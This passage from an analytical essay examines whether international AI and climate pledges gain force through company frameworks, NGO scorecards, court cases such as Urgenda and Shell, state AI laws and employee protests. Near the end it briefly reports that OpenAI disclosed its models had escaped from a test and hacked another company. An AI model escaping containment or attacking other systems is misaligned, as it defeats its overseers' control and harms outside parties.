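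Three of the ten companies would have had a framework without Seoul. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. The pledge can account for at most the other seven. Six of those companies, based in the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, published theirs in early February 2025. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, even if some of them would have published one eventually.

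After the deadline, hardly any other companies published a framework. Four more companies had signed the pledge by then, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks among the 20 signatories that December. Nvidia's was the only addition to the earlier list. The companies without one had little to fear from another bad grade, and no further summit deadline was approaching.

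The published frameworks also vary in content. METR found that nine of the 12 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contained both kinds of halting condition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four of these six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

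The Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks, but its promise to stop has no exception for a company whose competitors haven't stopped. Campaigners can quote that promise, but so far it hasn't prevented the retreat. The likely reason is that a pause costs far more than a report, as in the made-up figures above.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented attempt to hold a company to the Seoul text concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. On 25 March 2025, Google made an "experimental" version available free to anyone. It called the model its most capable yet but published no model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model works and how it was tested. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, counted three pledges that seemed to apply: one to the White House in July 2023, one under the G7's Hiroshima code that October, and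 the Seoul commitments.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation. She said there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. When Nolan and Kahn published their story on 9 April, Google had not answered their questions about whether the British or American institutes had tested the model. Experts they interviewed accused the company of putting speed ahead of openness.

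A week later Google published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager". The card didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that third parties had tested the model, but it didn't name them, and the longer report it published in late June didn't name them either.

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their representatives. As a result, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August. The letter asked Google DeepMind, which Hassabis heads, to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to say which agencies and other outsiders tested each model and when.

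Google replied that it was keeping its promises. A spokesperson told Fortune that Gemini 2.5, like other Google models, had undergone checks by "U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). (The article dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.) Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The statement to Fortune was therefore true but left out this timing.

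Whether Google broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of the paragraph on assessing risks before deployment, and openly violated the one on explaining the role of outsiders. The second charge is stronger, because Google didn't answer a direct question about it for months. But the text sets no date for the explanation, so Google could say that it gave one in August. Google could also say that it did its own testing before release and that outside testing at that stage was not "appropriate". The pledge leaves much more room for such arguments than a bacteria limit does.

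Other developers used similar leeway in what they published. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be frontier, and that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's.

The letter had many signatures but little power behind them. PauseAI UK's page now lists 63 parliamentarians, 14 of them from the House of Commons. The rest sit in the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They signed as individuals, and no committee summoned Google or threatened it with legislation.

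Google documented its later launches better. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a report under its safety framework, and its announcement listed AISI among those with early access. That meets much of the letter's third demand, but not its request for exact testing dates. In October 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI #190* that Gemini 4 Argon had come with "a robust safety report". About two weeks later, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, before the public could use it. Even a good report can therefore soon describe a model that is no longer the company's best.

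The campaign probably deserves credit for one disclosure. Google had declined to answer the question about AISI in April, but answered it when the letter came out. The improvement in later launches is much harder to attribute, because Google was also preparing for European and Californian rules that made safety frameworks compulsory, and it would have had to publish more even without the letter. Nothing in the case shows that Google changed a model or delayed a release because of the criticism.

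### Company reports and outside scorecards

The Hiroshima framework asks companies to report regularly, whether or not there has been a scandal. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire about how companies apply it. The questionnaire has seven parts, on subjects from risk assessment and security to labels for AI-generated content. The OECD published the first answers in April 2025.

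Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies took part in the first round, but Meta and xAI did not. Because every company answers the same questions, readers can see where one describes a procedure and another gives a general assurance. But companies write their own answers, the OECD doesn't check them against internal records, and a questionnaire about the whole company can't show whether it tested a particular model in time. Google submitted its answers the same spring it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

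The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades AI companies partly on these pledges. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including whether a company takes part in the Hiroshima framework and honours the Seoul commitments. Seven outside experts review the evidence and grade each company in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Seven of the nine companies also appear in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

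| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The average score rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. Six of the seven companies improved, but changes of a quarter of a point mean little when the indicators and some of the reviewers have also changed. The two companies new to this comparison, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored 0.87 and 0.33. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but more than two years later the institute was still asking both for a full safety framework.

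Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add their own safeguards. This objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why a company can't publish a framework it promised.

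Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered it after showing almost no interest at first. Tegmark is not a neutral source, but the response rate does show that five companies thought the survey worth answering. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't reply, and all four received a D- or an F.

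A scorecard based largely on published material will also reward publishing. If two developers run equally good tests and only one publishes them, that developer deserves credit for openness, but its models are no safer. The institute tries to correct for this by using benchmark results and a record of incidents, and its reviewers concluded that companies' stated commitments were an unreliable guide to their practice. Even so, a company that wants a better grade can usually write another document more easily than it can delay a model, much as a government could climb the Doing Business ranking by changing a rule on paper.

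Companies also have a reason to disclose less, because a detailed report gives critics more to criticize. As with the torture statistics, a developer that discloses more failures may look worse than one that has just as many but doesn't report them. Graders can reduce this problem by treating a missing result as a bad one.

### Evidence of safer conduct

Tests of models come closer to measuring conduct. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals survive common tricks. A developer can't improve its result by writing a longer report, but it could still train a model to do well on these particular tests. A model's refusals also don't show whether its developer protects the weights from theft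 or would stop training if it found something alarming.

A rising score wouldn't show that publicity was the cause, since customers also want models that don't misbehave. There are too few frontier developers to compare those that NGOs criticise with those they leave alone, but a tester could compare the weaknesses it publicises with those it doesn't. Suppose it finds 40 weaknesses in several companies' safeguards and privately tells each company about its own. It then publishes general descriptions of 20, chosen at random, without the details an attacker would need. Six months later, it retests all 40 and checks what the companies have written about them.

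| Result after six months | 20 publicised weaknesses | 20 weaknesses reported privately |
|---|---|---|
| Companies published an explanation | 16 | 6 |
| Companies fixed the weakness: publicity brings only disclosure | 11 | 11 |
| Companies fixed the weakness: publicity also improves conduct | 17 | 11 |

The last two rows show two possible results. In the first, publicity produces ten more explanations but no more repairs. In the second, it also produces six more repairs. The companies know about every weakness, so the difference would come from publicity rather than new information. The estimate of publicity's effect would be too low if companies also fixed the unpublished half of the list for fear that it would be published next.

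Even this would test only repairs that are fairly easy for a company to make. The more demanding promises in the Seoul text concern models that a company must hold back or stop developing. Testing those would require dated internal records showing that the company had planned a release, that an NGO or journalist pointed out a breach of the pledge, and that the company then delayed the release or changed the model despite a substantial loss to itself. It would also help to know whether a competitor with a similar model and the same legal duties, but under less criticism, went ahead with its release.

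## Whether domestic courts and statutes can give international rules legal force

A judge can order a government or company to do something that an international text only recommends, and a legislature can copy the text into a statute and add a fine.

In the bathing-water example, the swimmers' lawyer has several ways to use the agreement. Some constitutions let judges apply a ratified treaty directly, so she might sue over the bacteria limit itself. If that fails, she can rely on the duty of care, the general duty not to harm others through carelessness. The law rarely defines careful behaviour, and a judge may decide that a careful water company would stay within the limit. The secretariat's readings can also serve as evidence that the company knew about the bacteria, even if the limit has no legal standing in the country. Parliament may also write the limit into the water act, and a judge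 can then enforce it without relying on the agreement.

A statute leaves judges less to decide than the other routes do, but it needs a majority in parliament. People who have already lost the political argument can still use those other routes, as Dutch climate campaigners did.

### How a scientific range became a court order

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands in 2013 to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40 percent, or at least 25 percent, below 1990 levels by 2020. In 2015 a district court ordered the 25 percent cut. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made it final.

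The number came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In one of its scenarios, which offered a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, developed countries as a group cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020. The state argued that this range was not a binding rule, and the court agreed.

The district court relied on the duty of care in the Dutch civil code and used international texts to work out what that duty required. The higher courts relied directly on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply. The Convention protects the rights to life and to private and family life. A state that knows of a real and immediate risk to these rights must take suitable measures, and a risk can count as immediate even if the harm is decades away.

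This established a duty but not the size of the cut it required. To determine the size, the judges used what the European Court of Human Rights calls the common-ground method, which lets a court interpret the Convention in the light of other international texts, including non-binding ones, if they show wide agreement. Governments had endorsed the IPCC's range at successive climate conferences. In Cancún in 2010, for example, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol urged developed countries to raise their targets in line with it. The Dutch government had also agreed with the range. A minister told parliament in 2009 that a cut of 25 to 40 percent was necessary, and the national target was 30 percent until 2011, when the government lowered it to the European Union's 20 percent.

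The state also objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court replied that the UN climate convention makes each country responsible for its own share, and that Dutch emissions per person were very high. When the state said its emissions were a tiny part of the world's, the court answered that any country could escape its responsibility by that argument.

The state's main argument was that it could cut emissions more slowly before 2020 and catch up afterwards. The court noted that later cuts would have to be steeper and more expensive, and that the state had not explained how it would make them. The state's own method for setting targets also weakened its case. It had derived its 2030 target by drawing a straight line to its 2050 target, and when the appeal judges asked, it confirmed that the same line implied a 28 percent cut by 2020.

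The Supreme Court held that judges should set a figure like this only in clear-cut cases. It upheld the lowest number in the range and left the government to choose the measures. The legal scholars Nollkaemper and Burgers say the judgment largely discusses Dutch law, so lawyers elsewhere can't simply copy it. But the court's reading of the Convention held up fairly well. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights decided its first major climate case and found that Switzerland's weak climate policy had violated the right to private and family life.

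### What the Dutch state did

International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the measures that followed. The government ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close by the end of 2019 instead of 2024. In March 2020 it doubled that year's green energy subsidies from €2 billion to €4 billion, explicitly to help meet the Urgenda target. A cap on coal plants' output applied from 2022 to 2024, after the court's deadline.

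The country met the target in 2020, but emissions rebounded after the Covid-19 lockdowns and the reduction fell below 25 percent again. The court's order set a deadline for the reduction but did not require the country to maintain it.

It is hard to say how much of the cut the case produced. At the time of the appeal ruling, forecasters expected a reduction of 23 percent by 2020, with a range of 19 to 27 percent, so the order required only about 2 points more than the central forecast. Lockdowns alone could have produced that difference. But the forecast may already have included measures the government took because of the 2015 ruling.

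Part of the earlier improvement appeared only because officials had raised their estimate of 1990 emissions. If emissions fall from 100 to 80, the cut is 20 percent. If officials then revise the starting figure to 105, the cut becomes 24 percent, even though current emissions are still 80.

Even so, ministers wrote to parliament that they were taking particular measures because of the ruling. That is more direct evidence of cause than the statistical studies of acid rain could offer. The Hemweg closure, at least, would probably have come later without the case. (It may have saved less carbon across Europe than in the Netherlands, since power companies elsewhere could use emission permits the plant no longer needed.)

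### A duty without a number

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, tried to do the same to a company, Shell. Shell is not a party to any human rights treaty, so the claim relied on the duty of care. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2019 and 2030, including those from customers who burn its fuel. To decide what this duty required, the judges drew on the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and on the IPCC's estimate of the cuts the world needed.

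In November 2024 an appeal court reversed the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but it could not determine a percentage. Urgenda's range applied to countries, and governments had repeatedly accepted it. There was no comparable agreement on how much one oil company should cut, and a global average is a poor guide. For example, if Shell sells gas to a power station that used to burn a rival's coal, and the station's emissions fall from 100 to 50, the emissions counted as Shell's rise by 50 even though global emissions fall by 50.

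Shell's chief executive also argued that a court order would not reduce demand for petrol or heating (Insurance Journal, 2026). This argument is stronger against an order to a company than against an order to a state, because a competitor can take over the pumps if Shell stops selling fuel at a motorway station, whereas a government can regulate every seller in the country.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. It will review only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their reasoning, and will not consider new facts. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie (2026) says no country's top court has considered such a duty for a company before. NL Times' *New lawsuit against Shell* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie has meanwhile sued Shell again, over its plans to produce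 more gas.

French campaigners could use a 2017 law that requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to enforce it. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*).

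The Seoul commitments leave AI developers in much the same position as Shell after the appeal. Developers are supposed to set thresholds for severe risk, but the commitments contain no figure a judge could adopt. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is party. If governments agreed on a limit and kept endorsing it, a court would therefore have something closer to the IPCC's range.

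### The International Court of Justice's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The court said countries have a legal duty to prevent harm from their greenhouse gas pollution, and that breaching their climate obligations is a wrongful act. The opinion is not binding, though SpaceDaily says it carries political and legal weight.

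Campaigners have won important cases since the ICJ gave its opinion, but it is difficult to show that they won because of it. On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully approved three North Sea oil and gas fields, because it had not assessed the emissions from burning the oil and gas they produced. Little, Pedersen and colleagues report in *Campaigners hail landmark Norway ruling against oil licences* that the campaigners had already won in a district court in January 2024, eighteen months before the ICJ's opinion.

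Another advisory opinion had a clearer role in that case. Norway applies the EU's rules on environmental impact assessment, and the Norwegian appeal court asked the European Free Trade Association's court what those rules required. In May 2025 that court sided with the campaigners on every point, according to Greenpeace, one of the claimants. The appeal court then used the opinion and a European human rights judgment from October 2025 to rule against the state. An advisory opinion can therefore matter a good deal when it interprets a rule that already binds the country.

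The Norwegian ruling held the approvals for three oil fields invalid, but it did not stop production at the two already operating. The licences don't automatically lapse, and the ministry has to reassess the fields. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, finds both advances and setbacks in the judgment, measured against the directive's aim of making environmental decisions transparent and accountable.

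A Dutch case is more closely connected to the ICJ. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. The judges referred to the ICJ's opinion but based the ruling on the European Convention on Human Rights. After Urgenda, a Dutch court might well have reached the same result without the ICJ.

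### Why American courts are harder to use

Most frontier developers are American, and American courts are much less open to international rules. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and issued a binding order to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the president's instruction was law that Texas courts had to apply, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. Congress has to pass a statute before courts can apply a treaty, unless the treaty is meant to operate by itself in domestic courts.

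The binding judgment thus had less effect in Texas than the non-binding scientific range had in The Hague. The United States has not ratified any treaty on frontier AI, so an American judge would have even less international law to apply.

Claimants also need standing, the right to bring a case. In US federal courts, they must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A group of young Americans sued their government over climate change in 2015. An appeals court dismissed the case, *Juliana v. United States*, in 2020 because it ruled that judges could not provide the remedy the claimants wanted.

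Standing is especially hard to show for a danger that has not yet caused harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages for this, because the rest had faced a risk that had not materialised. Someone who fears that an AI model will help terrorists would have a similar problem, and everyone else would face the same risk. State courts can be more generous about standing, but they mostly apply state law. In 2024, for example, Montana's highest court ruled for young climate claimants under the state's constitution.

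### From international texts to AI laws

The best-documented case of an international AI text entering a statute is the definition of AI in the EU's final AI Act, which closely follows the one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised in November 2023. Both describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. According to the final Act's preamble, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

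This is real influence, but Europeans had helped write the OECD's definition, partly with the Act in mind. A definition determines which systems a law covers but doesn't make them safer.

The link between the Seoul commitments and American state laws is much less certain. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws resemble the Seoul commitments, including the thresholds and the explanation of how outsiders take part in assessments.

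The dates suggest caution about crediting Seoul with these laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, introduced an earlier bill in February 2024, three months before Seoul. That bill, which the governor vetoed, would already have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. SB 53's findings also describe published frameworks as an established industry practice. Seoul may still have helped indirectly, because several companies published their first framework just before its deadline, and legislators find it easier to require what most of an industry already does. To show that Seoul influenced the laws, researchers would need drafting notes that cite it, or features that the laws share with the Seoul text but not with the earlier bill or the companies' earlier frameworks.

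Illinois has a law on outside audits of AI developers. An audit duty goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate, so the law is even weaker evidence of Seoul's influence.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
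| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

These laws leave out the Seoul text's most demanding promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban disappeared when the governor negotiated changes to bring the law closer to California's. Under SB 53, a developer has to stop only if its own framework requires it, and it can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The European Commission can go further and restrict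 or withdraw a model.

The fines also vary greatly in strength. In the earlier made-up example, delaying a model for a month cost its developer $100 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. The European maximum, at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, exceeds $100 million once turnover passes about $3.3 billion. If the company sees only a one-in-four chance of paying the full fine, its turnover has to pass about $13.3 billion before the expected fine exceeds the cost of delay.

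The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. When a law requires companies to follow rules they wrote themselves, they can use vague wording in those rules as a defense.

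The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court, because only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. Its complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty. The European Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under the AI Act either, although its power to do so began in August 2026. In France, an NGO can go to court to enforce a company's published plan.

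### When a broken pledge is unlawful

A company may also face liability for a pledge that no AI law mentions. Under American consumer law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such statements even if they were voluntary.

The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Google under the US-EU Safe Harbor, an international privacy arrangement agreed in 2000. American companies could join by declaring that they followed its privacy principles, and Google did. When Google launched a social network called Buzz in 2010, it used information from people's Gmail accounts. The FTC alleged that this broke the principles and made Google's declaration false. In 2011 Google settled and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. A year later it paid $22.5 million over an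 alleged breach of that settlement.

A case based on the Seoul commitments would be harder than one based on Safe Harbor. The governments that designed Safe Harbor expected the FTC to enforce it, and companies regularly confirmed that they complied. The Seoul text is mostly about future conduct, and it lets companies change their approach. Breaking a promise is not normally deception if the company meant to keep it when it made the promise. A company takes a greater legal risk if it says it has tested a model when it hasn't. SB 53 covers this directly by prohibiting materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework.

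Specific claims are also easier to challenge than general ones. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of medical records to hospitals and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. By contrast, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that investors could not sue Hewlett-Packard over its chief executive's violations of its published ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. A claim such as "We develop AI responsibly" is much more like the ethics code than the error rate, so it would probably be hard to challenge.

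Members of the public could once bring such cases more easily. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998 over its public claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in 2002, and Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the claims were false. In 2004 the state's voters limited these suits to people who had lost money or property. A customer who paid for an AI service because of a false safety claim might still be able to sue, but an NGO that had lost no money or property could not.

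To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused actual harm. The Seoul commitments could help show carelessness, although breaking them would not prove it. Signatories promised to follow "current best practices" such as internal and external testing for severe threats, so a developer that skipped such testing would struggle to call it unusual or impractical. Pointing out that competitors also skipped it would not be a safe defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. The International AI Safety Report could help show that a danger was known before somebody was hurt.

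Existing AI cases have not tested this. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that it cut safety testing short to launch GPT-4o. But OpenAI released that model on 13 May 2024, eight days before signing the Seoul commitments. In a case over another teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let the main claims against Character.AI go forward in May 2025. The parties later settled, so no court decided what reasonable care required.

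### Which ruling would settle it

The Dutch Supreme Court's Shell judgment, due in 2027, will be the next important test for companies. If it restores the 45 percent target, or tells another court to set one, it will have turned a non-binding international figure into an order against a private company. If it keeps the duty but sets no figure, campaigners will know they need a more specific standard before they sue. It could also reject the duty altogether. Shell moved its headquarters to London in 2022, so its response to an order would show how far a national court can control a business that operates across borders.

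For AI, a fine under SB 53 would show that the statute works but not that an international text contributed to it. A case outside the statute's coverage would reveal more. Suppose a company that signed the Seoul pledge, but is too small to count as a large developer under SB 53, skips outside testing, and its model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues for negligence. If the judge relies on the pledge to decide what testing was reasonable, and would have had no comparable standard without it, the pledge will have had a legal effect. If the judge finds the same standard in ordinary industry practice, the pledge will have added little. A ruling that the pledge's phrase "as appropriate" is too vague to apply would prevent courts from using the current text this way, but not a more precise one.

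Even if the hospital won, the harm would already have happened. To prevent harm, a court or regulator would have to order a developer to hold back a model because it exceeded an internationally agreed threshold, and the developer would have to obey while competitors kept selling theirs.

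## Whether employees can carry international norms into a company

A court or regulator can stop a dangerous release only if it hears about the danger in time. The developer's own staff usually know first, because they run the tests and read the results. They can pressure the company by refusing to do work it needs or by telling outsiders what they know.

### Leaving and telling

Employees can put pressure on a company by refusing to work when it can't easily replace them. In the earlier made-up example, delaying a model by a month costs its developer $100 million. Suppose each researcher who resigns costs the company $500,000 a month until a successor is found and trained, which takes four months. Each resignation then costs $2 million, so the company would rather accept the delay than lose more than 50 researchers. If it could replace people in one month, it would accept the delay only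 to avoid losing more than 200.

The researchers also have something to lose. If each would forfeit $1 million in shares by leaving, somebody who resigns alone loses that money and changes nothing. They need to know that about 50 others will leave too, and a petition is an easy way to find out. But because signing is easy, managers have to guess how many signatories would really leave. If one in twenty would, about 1,000 people have to sign to make the threat believable.

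Revealing a hidden fact takes only one person, and it doesn't matter whether the company can replace her. It matters how many people know the fact and how likely each is to speak. If n people know, and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 people each have an independent 2 percent chance of informing on the company, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With ten people it is 18 percent. A law that protected informants might raise each person's chance to 5 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten informs would then be 40 percent. In practice colleagues don't decide independently, because they own shares in the same company, have signed similar contracts and can see what happened to the last person who complained.

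Those contracts can give employees a strong reason to stay silent. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down only after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws cover reports of illegal acts and the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

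### Informing on one's own government

Writers on arms control have discussed reports by insiders since the 1940s. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project on grounds of conscience, called the idea societal verification. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that inspectors and instruments could verify deep cuts in nuclear weapons but not their abolition, because a state that hid even a few bombs in a disarmed world could blackmail the others. He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to require every member state to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report breaches to an international authority. Informing on one's government would then no longer count as treason.

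Rotblat expected this to work especially well for nuclear weapons because a secret programme needs many specialists, and any of them might talk. He cited a 1958 poll in six countries in which at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were more willing than other people (84 percent compared with 69 percent). However, reporting a secret programme is much harder than telling a pollster you would.

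Rotblat acknowledged that a government planning to cheat could flood the authority with false reports, so he proposed ignoring anonymous ones and checking each informant's good faith. He also acknowledged that few people in a dictatorship would dare to report anything, but he hoped that international monitoring offices inside the country would help.

Governments never adopted the idea. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) reports that the governments negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause". Interest had already moved towards technology. Bansak (2012) quoted Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms-control official, on how citizens might one day detect breaches with sensors in their phones. Independent analysts now search commercial satellite images for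 suspicious sites. Rotblat had wanted citizens to watch their own governments, but Al-Sayed and colleagues point out that most of these analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to look at countries their own governments already distrust.

The Soviet biological weapons programme breached a weak treaty for some fifteen years before the first senior insider exposed it. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors, and secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it from the early 1970s, though most knew only their own part. The insider who exposed it, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. It then took private pressure from Britain and the United States before President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it,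 and Western officials doubted that all of it had stopped.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known case of employees changing an AI company's policy dates from 2018, when Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage in Project Maven. In April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned.

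On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Six days later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The protest very probably caused Google to stop. Leaked emails show that Google had expected revenue from such work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, so it had a commercial reason to continue. But even the larger sum was tiny for a company that took in more than $100 billion in 2017, whereas losing AI specialists to competitors could have hurt it badly. The Pentagon, however, continued the programme with other contractors.

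In their letter, the employees appealed to Google's own values and reputation; they were not enforcing an international rule. More than a thousand academics who supported them urged the company to back a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but no such treaty existed. The protest led Google to add a reference to international law to its policy, which is perhaps the closest the employees came to bringing an international norm into the company.

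In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, it removed the list of things it would not do with AI. The new principles still mention international law and human rights as standards that Google's oversight should align with, but they no longer name any work the company will refuse.

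### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026: *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

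The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign if they thought the world should prepare to act, even if they saw no reason to act now. Some signed despite considerable doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

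Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed the letter, so staff were hardly confronting their managers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's aim in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The endorsements required no action from the companies, because the signatories were asking the government to act.

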